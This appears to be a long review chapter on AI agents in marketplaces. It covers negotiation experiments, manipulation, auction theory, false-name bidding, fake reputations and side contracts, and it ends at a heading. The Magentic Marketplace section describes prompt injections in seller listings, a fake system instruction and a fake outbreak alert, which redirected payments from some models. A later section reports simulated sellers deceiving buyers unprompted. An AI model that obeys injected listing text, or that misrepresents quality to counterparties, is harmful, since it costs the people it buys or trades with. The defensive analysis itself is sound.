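In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study agents that buy and sell. An assistant agent acts for each customer, and a service agent acts for each restaurant or contractor. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searches, sends questions, receives priced proposals and pays for one of them. The purchase is worth twice the average price of the items to the customer if it meets every requirement and nothing otherwise, but the customer pays for it either way.

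The researchers ran each experiment five times, in markets with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When the assistants received only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible result for customers.

To test manipulation, the researchers rewrote some businesses' descriptions. One version claimed a Michelin listing and a James Beard nomination, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more contained prompt injections. The milder one was disguised as a system instruction to always choose this restaurant. The stronger one was written as an emergency alert, claiming that an E. coli outbreak had closed one rival and that the FBI was investigating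 others.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly responded to any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models (GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B), the injections often redirected every payment to the attacker. The fake awards and reviews also won extra payments from the two small models.

Replying first influenced agents' choices more than any of the lies did. Agents chose the first proposal they received in 60–100% of cases and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first business to reply, but the advantage was only about 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%) when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors, their mildest case. Sonnet 4.5, which had best resisted the fake awards and injections, took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

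Taking the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but an agent that pays at once can't find out whether a better one was coming. A seller with a mediocre product can exploit this by using a fast server to answer first, without making any false statement for the buyer's agent to detect. This problem should be fixed in the protocol. A marketplace could hold all proposals until a closing time and then deliver them together in random order, though customers would have to wait a little longer.

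The customers' total gain also fell when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Someone with a supply of false identities could flood the results on purpose, though nobody did in that experiment.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation, which suggests that newer models may handle crude injections well, but it also acted hastily, so we can't assume that they compare offers. Rerunning the test with current models would be useful, especially if the sellers' agents rewrote their lies after each failure.

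### Losing without noticing

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in a market on the workplace chat service Slack. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

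That was one of two runs that used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

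These estimates cover only completed sales, and the agents chose which sales to complete. If Opus was also better at finding good opportunities, the figures overstate its skill at haggling.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. Anthropic did not make the market adversarial, so the experiment did not test attacks, but it suggests that complaints are a poor way to discover them. The owner of a manipulated agent sees a price and a plausible conversation, and would need the result of a better negotiation to tell that the price was bad.

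Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to whether it sold an item or what price it got. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which analysed a large competition between AI negotiators, found that dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, but that warmth was important for success overall. The two results may not conflict, because the first came from colleagues trading items such as ping-pong balls, who had less to bargain over.

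### Good averages and bad contracts

In Liang and Xu's main experiment, which is closer to business procurement, a buyer and a seller have ten rounds to agree on how many units the buyer will order and the total price. Each unit costs $30 to make and retails for $60. The buyer knows whether demand for the product is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

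Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of itself, in a total of 2,160 negotiations. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Once Liang and Xu discounted for delay, the models captured 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. That loss comes from the discount factors in the prompts. A round between two programs takes seconds, so a real firm might lose very little by waiting for a third round.

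Some contracts were far worse than average. The prompts instructed agents to refuse any deal that would lose them money, yet with GPT-4o-mini at least one side accepted an expected loss in 36.2% of negotiations. The rate averaged 19.2% for the weakest model from each company and was zero for the three strongest models. Most of the agents that accepted these deals were buyers that had overestimated their revenue without being tricked.

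An ordinary program can catch this kind of mistake by computing the expected profit before the agent signs, a check that Liang and Xu recommend for weaker models. The check would also stop a manipulated agent from accepting a loss, as long as its inputs come from the principal and not from the conversation. The agent could still give away nearly all of the profit.

The models also departed from Rubinstein's predictions about patience, even though every agent knew both sides' discount factors. When the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the equilibrium gave the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but the model buyers got 40.2%. When the buyer was the more patient side, the model buyers got 70.9% instead of the predicted 91%. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than predicted. Patience still affected the division more than any other factor in the experiment. It accounted for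 90% of the variation that the factors explained, but together they explained only 15% of the total variation.

This preference for even splits probably limits how much a party can gain by lying about patience, but it doesn't protect every model equally. Qwen3-Max kept only 21% of the surplus when it sold to Gemini 3 Pro, and a counterparty that can recognise which model it faces will know when to press for a larger share.

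### Checking the messages

Albayaydh and Zhao put a program between the two agents that checks each A2A message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. Every offer must state its turn number, the proposed division and the final turn. The program returns offers that break a firm rule, for example by giving out more of an item than exists. It delivers but flags offers that look like mistakes, such as one that is worse for the sender than its previous one.

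One of the rules sets the final turn at the start of the negotiation and prevents anyone from changing it. This defends directly against a false last round, because an agent can read the true deadline in the message and ignore what the other side says about it. The rule can't help with the claim that a rival client wants the slot, because that claim is about the world outside the protocol. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their program misses manipulation in ordinary language when the message fits the required format.

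They tested the idea on a trade with two goods, 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their joint value is 400. If they split both goods evenly, which looks fair, it is only 300, or 75% of the maximum. Two Llama models each ran 30 trials per condition, always against a copy of themselves:

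| Model | Condition | Agreement | Share of best joint value, when they agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
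| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Agreement reached 100% with the fixed format alone, so that result can't be attributed to the checks. It is doubtful that even the format helped, because two of the three failures in the smaller model's free conversations were real agreements that the researchers' software had failed to recognise. Counting them puts the true agreement rate near 97%. With 30 trials, a difference of one or two deals could easily be chance, and 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The checks made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, but that model still did little better than an even split.

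The sample is large enough to support the other main result, a gap between two models in the truthful auction. Llama 4 Scout always bid its exact value, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one of 30 trials. The item was worth 90 to the bidder, and Llama 3.1 8B's bids ranged from 75 to 100. It never lost the item through these errors, because its rivals valued it at only 65 and 40. Against rivals with valuations closer to 90, the same bids could have lost an item worth buying or won one at a loss.

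A proof that truthful bidding is best therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will bid truthfully. More capable models can also make a different mistake. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that some of Claude Sonnet 5's bidding plans correctly derived the best bid for the wrong auction, one in which the winner pays its own bid. An attacker might only have to mislead a capable agent about the payment rule to make it bid badly.

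Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a third task, in which three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs. The agents reached agreement in one of 24 trials before the researchers used up their daily allowance of model calls. Because of a programming oversight, the prompts for this task were the same in all conditions, and the researchers had not saved the conversations. The agents may have failed because the problem was hard, the model was small or six rounds were too few, so the result is little evidence of whether checking helps when more than two parties negotiate.

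### A limit on every bargaining protocol

Even if designers could eliminate every false deadline, fake award and injection, some worthwhile deals would still fail. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this is unavoidable when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them.

Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller whose values are independent and come from continuous, overlapping ranges, so that neither can be sure a deal is worthwhile at all. No protocol can then guarantee all of the following:

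- The parties trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
- Each party does best by acting on its true value, given that the other does too.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

For example, suppose a translation job is worth anything from €0 to €100 to the buyer and costs the seller anything from €0 to €100, with every amount equally likely. Following the logic of a second-price auction, a mechanism could charge the buyer the seller's stated cost and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither could then get a better price by lying. But if the job is worth €80 and costs €50, the buyer pays €50 and the seller receives €80, so somebody else has to contribute €30. This subsidy always equals the gain from the trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that no cleverer scheme can avoid a subsidy.

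Without a subsidy, the buyer has a reason to offer less than its value, and the seller has a reason to ask for more than its cost. In one simple protocol, both parties write down a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. With the values above, in one equilibrium the buyer writes two-thirds of its value plus €8.33, and the seller writes two-thirds of its cost plus €25. If the buyer values the job at €80 and the seller's cost is €60, the buyer writes €61.67 and the seller writes €65, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of €20.

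In this equilibrium, the parties trade only when the gain is at least €25. The average gain is €14.06 per pair, about 16% less than the €16.67 it would be if every worthwhile deal went through. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that for these ranges no unsubsidised protocol can achieve a higher average gain.

The problem remains even if the agents never lie, because an honest agent still reports whatever value its principal gave it, and the manufacturer has good reason to tell its agent that the manual is worth €360 instead of €500. The theorem would not apply if each side could prove its true value, but a firm rarely records what a translation is worth to it anywhere a program could check.

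The high agreement rates in the experiments don't contradict the theorem, because Liang and Xu, and Albayaydh and Zhao, both set tasks in which some deal was always worthwhile. In markets where a worthwhile deal isn't guaranteed, users should be suspicious of a protocol that advertises 100% agreement, because at least some of its deals must lose somebody money.

Competition reduces the loss from exaggeration because, with many buyers and sellers, a single party's exaggeration has little effect on the price, so the party has less to gain from it. This works only if the competitors are separate parties.

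## Fake bidders and dishonest auctioneers

A firm can pose as several competitors by registering several agents, and an auctioneer can invent a competitor. In a second-price auction for one item, false names don't help a bidder, because an extra bid can only raise the price the bidder pays. They can help when an auction sells several items together.

### The VCG mechanism

Suppose the seller offers two hours of computer time. Birch has a job that needs both hours, so it bids €8 for the pair and nothing for a single hour. Alder can use each hour separately and values each at €5.

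The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to cases like this. Bidders state what each combination of items is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each bidder then pays what its presence costs the others:

*p*ᵢ = *W*₋ᵢ − *V*₋ᵢ.

Here *W*₋ᵢ is the highest total value the other bidders could get if bidder *i* were absent, and *V*₋ᵢ is the total value they get in the chosen allocation. With one item for sale, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

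If bidder *i* wins items worth *v*ᵢ to it, its gain is *v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ = (*v*ᵢ + *V*₋ᵢ) − *W*₋ᵢ. Its bid can't change *W*₋ᵢ. The sum in brackets is the total value of the allocation, which the mechanism maximises if bidder *i* is honest, so lying can't increase its gain.

If Alder bids honestly, it wins both hours because its €10 bid beats Birch's €8. Birch loses the €8 of value it would have had without Alder, so Alder pays €8 and gains €2.

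### One firm, two names

Alder now registers a second agent under the name Cedar. Alder bids €8 for the first hour and Cedar bids €8 for the second, and together they outbid Birch.

Without Alder, the best total for the others would be €8, from either Cedar or Birch. With Alder, the others' total is still €8, because Cedar gets an hour for which it bid €8. Alder therefore pays 8 − 8 = €0, and Cedar pays nothing for the same reason. Each name pays only for the harm it does on its own, so neither pays for Birch's loss, which the two cause together.

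| Alder's bids | *W*₋ᵢ | *V*₋ᵢ | Payment per name | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name, €5 per hour | €8 | €0 | €8 | €8 |
| Two names, €5 for one hour each | €8 | €5 | €3 | €6 |
| Two names, €8 for one hour each | €8 | €8 | €0 | €0 |

Splitting the bid saves money even without exaggeration, as the middle row shows. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives a similar example in which the payment falls from 12 to 10.

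The attack carries some risk. If another firm bids €7 for the first hour alone, Alder has to pay €7 for an hour worth €5 to it. Splitting its bid between two names can also increase Alder's total payment. Suppose Birch would pay €4 for either hour but has no use for a second one. Alder then pays €4 in total for both hours if it bids under one name, but €4 for each hour, or €8 in total, if it bids under two.

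### Why no efficient auction is safe

Yokoo and colleagues call an auction false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding its true values under one name, whatever the others do. An auction is efficient if it always gives the items to the bidders who value them most in total. Yokoo and colleagues proved that an auction of several items cannot be both false-name-proof and efficient.

The theorem assumes that bidders care only about the items they get and what they pay, and that some of them may want items only as a set. A bidder can stay out without paying anything, can use at least two names, and cannot impersonate another real bidder. The auctioneer doesn't know which names belong to the same bidder.

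To prove this with the numbers above, suppose an auction is efficient and false-name-proof, two separate firms each value one hour at €5, and Birch offers €8 for the pair. An efficient auction must give the hours to the two firms, which value them at €10 in total. Either firm would still have to win if it valued its hour at just over €3, because that plus the other's €5 exceeds €8. A winner's price can't depend on its own bid, so neither firm can pay more than about €3.

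A single firm that values each hour at €5 must then pay no more than about €6 for both, or it would pretend to be two firms. If a firm values each hour at €3.50, efficiency requires Birch to win, because Birch's €8 is more than the firm's €7. But the firm can claim to value each hour at €5, win both and pay about €6 for something worth €7 to it. The firm gains by lying, so no such auction exists.

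A false-name-proof auction therefore has to waste some value. The simplest one sells everything as a single bundle. If two separate firms each value one hour at €5, the bundle still goes to Birch, which produces €8 of value when €10 was possible. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), by Yokoo and colleagues, proposes a protocol that did better in simulations but still can't guarantee efficiency.

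For many goods, the problem doesn't arise. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan proved in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (2006) that a bidder gains nothing from false names under VCG if the combined valuation of all the other bidders is submodular, meaning that an extra item adds less value the more items they already have. Identical hours of computing may meet this condition when nobody needs a minimum number of them, but it fails for a set of tasks that is useless unless every part gets done.

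### Fees, deposits and verified identities

In 2002 the worry was that one person could bid under several e-mail addresses, but that person still had to work out and place each bid. The owner of an AI agent can copy the program, give each copy a wallet and coordinate all their bids automatically. Registering the copies isn't very hard. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports single transactions that registered up to 182 agents under it. Many of these registrations are innocent, because platforms register agents for their customers, so an auctioneer can't treat one wallet with many agents as proof of fraud.

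Charging a fee for each name can make things worse. In the example, Alder gains €2 if it bids honestly under one name and €10 if it uses two. With a fee of €3 per name, it would lose €1 by bidding honestly but still make €4 by cheating. Only a fee of €5 or more removes the profit from cheating, but any fee above €2 is enough to make an honest firm stay out. The auctioneer can't charge for second names alone, because it doesn't know which they are.

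A refundable deposit costs the attacker only the temporary use of its money, because each bid is valid by itself and the auctioneer has no grounds for keeping the deposit. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) describes a variant in which a bidder withdraws some of its false-name bids after seeing the result. Deposits help against this variant because the auctioneer can see the withdrawal and penalise it.

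Votes allow a neater use of deposits. The online arbitration service Kleros chooses jurors in proportion to the money they have staked, so splitting a stake among many names gives no extra weight, as Sun and colleagues point out. Weighting bidders by stake wouldn't work for an auction, which has to identify who values the hour most, and that may not be the richest bidder.

Verified identity is the most promising of the three, provided it identifies the principal instead of just a cryptographic key and the rules allow each principal only one bidder. Even with company registration, a principal could bid through subsidiaries. Requiring verified identity also excludes the anonymous participants whom open agent markets are meant to admit, so it makes most sense for expensive contracts.

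These theoretical results show that an opportunity for false-name bidding exists, but not how often an AI agent would discover it or take the risk.

### The auctioneer's own fake bid

An auctioneer can also bid under a false name, after seeing everyone else's bids. In the second-price auction where Alder bids €10 and Birch bids €6, the auctioneer can invent a bid of €9.90 and charge Alder that amount. Unlike the intruder in the earlier example, the auctioneer doesn't have to break into the system. Alder can't tell that the bid is fake, because a real competitor could have bid €9.90.

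*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) develops a theory of deviations of this kind. It calls a deviation safe if everything each bidder observes has an innocent explanation, and an auction credible if the auctioneer can't expect to gain from any safe deviation. It cites a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

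Their main result is a trilemma for optimal auctions, which are those that maximise the seller's expected revenue. Such an auction can have any two of the following properties but not all three:

| Auction, with a suitable minimum price | Static: one sealed bid each | Strategy-proof: honest bidding is best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
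| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so an invented rival bid can't raise the price. But Alder would gain nothing by winning with a bid of €10, so it now has to bid less and guess the lowest amount that would still win.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. The auctioneer could pretend that Birch is still bidding, but it doesn't know when Alder will quit, so bluffing at or above the optimal minimum price doesn't raise its expected revenue. Suppose each firm's value is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €12, which makes the optimal minimum price €6. If Birch drops out at €6, the auctioneer knows only that Alder's value lies between €6 and €12. Selling now brings in €6. If the auctioneer pushes the price to €9.90, Alder stays with probability 2.1/6, so the expected revenue is €3.47.

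The trilemma applies to auctions of a single item in which only the winner pays and bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution. It also assumes that the auctioneer talks to each bidder in private, as an agent running an auction through separate A2A conversations would. The problem would disappear if all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same time.

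*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the optimal first-price auction stops being credible when the seller has private information about its own cost, whereas an ascending auction can still work. This matters for agents that sell services, because a provider usually knows its costs better than its customers do.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to markets where AI agents buy services that share limited capacity, such as computing and network links. In the paper's computed examples, phantom bids raised the operator's revenue by about 0.9–2.2% of the total value the market created. This is much smaller than a price rise from €6 to €9.90, but an operator that runs millions of auctions might find it worthwhile. The figures come from models of small markets, so they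 are weak evidence of how much real operators take.

One remedy is to have one party run the auction and another receive the money. An operator with no share in the revenue has no reason to inflate prices. This protection fails if the operator owns even a small stake in a party that receives the revenue.

### Sealing the bids

Cryptography can relax the trilemma, but it requires a second round of messages. A cryptographic commitment hides a bid and prevents the bidder from changing it later. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) analyses an auction in which every bidder first sends a commitment, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to every bidder. The bidders then open their commitments to reveal their bids, and the usual rules determine the winner and the price.

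The auctioneer can no longer see Alder's €10 bid and then invent one of €9.90, because the deadline for new commitments has passed. It can still cheat by committing to fake bids of €7, €8, €9 and €11 before the deadline. After Alder reveals €10, the auctioneer reveals the three lower fake bids and claims that the fourth bidder has vanished. Cancelling the auction whenever a bidder vanishes would let any prankster stop a sale.

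Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining every bidder that fails to open its commitment and giving the money to the winner, so hiding the €11 bid now costs the auctioneer money. Whether any fine is large enough to deter the auctioneer depends on how bidders' values are distributed.

If the distribution of bidders' values has a monotone hazard rate, meaning that a remaining bidder becomes no less likely to drop out at the next small increase as the price rises, a suitable fine makes the auction optimal, truthful and credible. For a broader class of distributions, the auctioneer's possible gain from cheating can be made as small as desired. For some distributions in which very high values are relatively common, the scheme fails even with a single real bidder.

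Many other cryptographic protocols assume that most participants are honest. An auction can't rely on that assumption, because the auctioneer can create thousands of fake bidders. The fine works without an honest majority, but someone has to hold a deposit from every bidder large enough to cover it.

Advertising markets offer some evidence that buyers care about this problem. Ferreira and Weinberg report that a desire for transparency led major advertising exchanges to replace second-price auctions with first-price ones, even though this meant giving up truthful bidding.

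### Control of the queue

Whoever decides the order of transactions can profit without inventing any bids. On many blockchains, transactions are visible before they take effect, and the operator that assembles the next block chooses their order.

Suppose an automated exchange holds €100 and 100 tokens, and sets its price so that the two amounts always multiply to 10,000. An agent orders €10 worth of tokens. If its order goes first, the exchange ends up with €110 and 90.91 tokens, so the agent receives 9.09 tokens.

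The block's operator sees the order and puts its own €10 purchase ahead of it. The operator gets the 9.09 tokens, and the agent, buying at the higher price, gets only 7.58, which is 17% fewer for the same money. The operator then sells its tokens for €11.80, making €1.80, ignoring fees. Each transaction is valid and correctly signed.

The agent would limit its loss by stating in its order the minimum number of tokens it will accept. The exchange could also collect orders for a few seconds and fill them all at the same price, so that their sequence wouldn't matter. Traders can seal their orders until the sequence is fixed, or the exchange can publish a sequencing rule that anyone can check.

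Reordering is a familiar problem on blockchain exchanges, but there is little evidence about how it affects AI agents. Sun and colleagues list fair ordering among the requirements for agent marketplaces, though their experiments are about whether payments follow proper acceptance of the work.

An agent marketplace also has a queue, even without a blockchain. If buyers' agents favour the first proposal they receive, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, the operator could sell the first place to a business without altering any proposal.

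Shuffling the proposals would remove that power, but it would make false names useful again. A seller with one name among ten has a 10% chance of coming first. If it registers nine more names and the other sellers add none, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or about 53%. Yokoo and colleagues make the same point about an auction that picks its winner at random from everyone willing to pay a fixed price.

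### Fake reputations

Buyers could ignore the seller's extra names if ratings showed which sellers were good. ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum in January 2026, includes a reputation registry where anyone can rate an agent except its owner or authorised operator. Xiong and colleagues collected all the records on three blockchains up to 13 May, covering more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings. On each chain, at most 15% of agents had both a valid registration file and a declared service.

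The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the contract places almost no limit on the size of a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)τ − *nm* moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Capping each rating at 100 helps less than one might expect, because most agents have few ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four perfect ones to reach 90. On each chain the median agent needed only one. The median cost of that rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues compare the Base figure with the $0.70 in payments that the median agent there had received, 259 times as much. An attacker wouldn't necessarily capture that $0.70, but a small fraction of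 it would cover the cost of the rating.

Someone already seems to be producing ratings in bulk. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from a common source:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Unrelated customers of the same exchange could share a source of money, so a shared source alone is not proof. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels repeatedly, which suggests automation. Their motives are less clear, because among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The study didn't test whether anyone lost money by trusting these scores.

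The specification allows reviewers to attach proof of payment, but on every chain at least 98.7% of ratings included neither proof nor a link to a task. Requiring proof would stop the simplest fraud, but a seller could still pay itself through a second wallet for only the network fee.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make self-payment useless. The system looks for providers that share customers with the ones a buyer already pays. Suppose a buyer regularly pays a translation service, and other customers of that service also pay a glossary provider. Those payments count in the glossary provider's favour, but each customer's influence depends on how much it has spent at the translation service. An attacker can create a thousand fake customers, but it has to spend real money at a business it doesn't own before any of them count. If it spends *m* dollars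 there, its score can't exceed *m*, however many fake customers it creates.

Ramji and colleagues tested this on 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. They simulated an attacker trying to become the top recommendation for 813 buyers. The attack cost $358 under a simple count of shared customers and $8,259 under the strongest of their three formulas. That formula predicted where buyers would go next almost as well as the simple count, ranking the right provider first for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 23.2%.

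Big buyers remain attractive targets. The largest had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291. The accuracy metric measures how well the system predicts purchases, not whether it finds good services. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker, so it doesn't cover a seller that behaves well for months before it cheats.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse that seller. In simplified form, cheating pays when

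*G* + *V*new − κ > *V*old,

where *G* is what the seller can steal now, *V*old and *V*new are the future profits from keeping its name and from starting again, and κ is the cost of restarting. If a good name is worth €500, a new one €450 and restarting costs €1, any theft above €51 is worthwhile. A better reputation raises *V*old, but it also brings in larger jobs and therefore raises *G*. A stake that the seller forfeits if it cheats makes theft less attractive, but it also makes honest work more expensive. This is a theoretical model, and Gatta and colleagues don't estimate its values from real agents.

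*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated sellers exploit reputation systems. GPT-4o agents traded goods whose quality only the seller knew before the sale. With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented quality without being told to. They deceived buyers less when they could stake money on a claim and would lose it if the claim proved false. Buyers in the simulation always learned the true quality after the purchase, which is much harder with a translation into a language the buyer can't read. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents would cheat.

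*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much a buyer can lose by relying on ratings, rather than trying to make the ratings reliable. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects buyer and seller. If honest agents have extended €10 of trust to each of two dishonest ones, they can lose at most €20 in total. The attackers can't raise that limit by inventing thousands of further agents that trust one another without limit, because every payment to those agents still has to pass through the same two links.

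The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. However, the system needs some agents that everyone trusts from the start. Approving a typical payment on Ethereum also costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is more than the median x402 payment of one cent in Ramji and colleagues' data.

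## Side contracts that change the outcome of a game

Agents can change the outcome of a game by binding themselves outside the protocol, even when every agent is a separate, verified party and the auctioneer is honest. A side contract is a separate binding agreement or program that changes how a party plays the main game. The program that would delete the Polish translation unless €390 arrived was a side contract, and it made the threat credible when it would otherwise have been a bluff.

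A proof that a protocol is safe usually covers only moves inside the protocol. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies what happens when players can also deploy programs that nobody can revoke and that can react to each other's code.

### The coin game

Their simplest example has two players. One owns a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other, the threatener, can then trigger a disaster that hurts both. Having the coin is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0. The original disaster is nuclear annihilation, but a payoff of −1 for each player is enough to illustrate the point. Writing the threatener's payoff first, the possible outcomes are:

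- The owner hands over the coin: (1, 0).
- The owner keeps it and the threatener accepts this: (0, 1).
- The owner keeps it and the threatener punishes both: (−1, −1).

Without contracts, the owner keeps the coin. The threatener can say it will punish the owner for this, but punishing would give the threatener −1 instead of 0, so the owner ignores the threat. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the threatener gets 0 and the owner gets 1.

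Now let the threatener deploy a contract before the game starts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a contract as a cut in the game tree, which means that a player removes some of its own future moves. The threatener has three contracts to choose from:

| Contract | The owner's best reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | Keep the coin | (0, 1) |
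| Removes "punish" | Keep the coin | (0, 1) |
| Removes "accept" | Hand it over | (1, 0) |

The threatener picks the last one and gets the coin, and the disaster never happens. This is a Stackelberg attack, in which the attacker deploys a side contract to commit to a strategy, which moves the game to an outcome the attacker prefers. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a dominant firm that commits to its strategy before its rival moves.

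When several players have contracts, they deploy them in sequence, and an earlier contract can depend on a later one. The first player can therefore commit to doing one thing if the second player deploys a particular contract and another if the second player deploys anything else. This is stronger than ordinary commitment because the first player can punish the second for its choice of contract as well as for its moves.

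### Testing a game for resilience

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg *k*-resilient if giving contracts to any *k* players, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Write *G* for the game, *P* for an ordered list of *k* different players, and *C*ₚ(*G*) for the same game with contracts for those players in that order. The condition is

*C*ₚ(*G*) ≅ *G* for every such list *P*,

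where ≅ means that every subgame perfect equilibrium of either game has a counterpart in the other with the same payoffs for everyone. A game with *n* players is fully resilient if it is *n*-resilient. The coin game isn't even 1-resilient.

Checking this by brute force quickly becomes infeasible. A player with 30 two-way decisions can keep both options or remove either one at each, which makes 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible contracts. For two players who can see all earlier moves, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a much faster method. The player with the first contract is the leader, and the player with the second is the follower. The method works from the ends of the game tree back to the start, recording at each point the inducible region, which is the set of outcomes the leader can bring about.

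1. At an end point, the region contains just that outcome.
2. Where the follower moves, an outcome from one branch stays in the region only if the other branch's region contains something worse for the follower.
3. Where the leader moves, everything from both branches stays. The leader can also add any outcome further down the tree that the follower prefers to something already in the region.
4. At the start of the game, the leader chooses its favourite outcome from the region.

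The addition in step 3 is possible because the follower can also bind itself, so the leader can demand that the follower commit in advance to a move it would not otherwise make.

Suppose the threatener leads in the coin game. If the owner keeps the coin, the threatener moves next, so by step 3 the region there is {(0, 1), (−1, −1)}. If the owner hands it over, the region is {(1, 0)}. The owner moves at the start, so step 2 applies. It keeps (1, 0) because the owner prefers 0 to the −1 in the other branch, and (0, 1) because the owner prefers 1 to the 0 in the other branch. It removes the disaster, (−1, −1), because the other branch has nothing worse for the owner. The region is therefore {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, and the threatener picks (1, 0).

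The algorithm's running time grows at most with the square of the size of the tree, and running it twice, once with each player as leader, shows whether a two-player game is resilient. In general the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. With three players and hidden moves, even checking resilience against a single contract is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and a payment protocol with two parties and half a dozen possible endings is easy to check.

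### A threat against a threat

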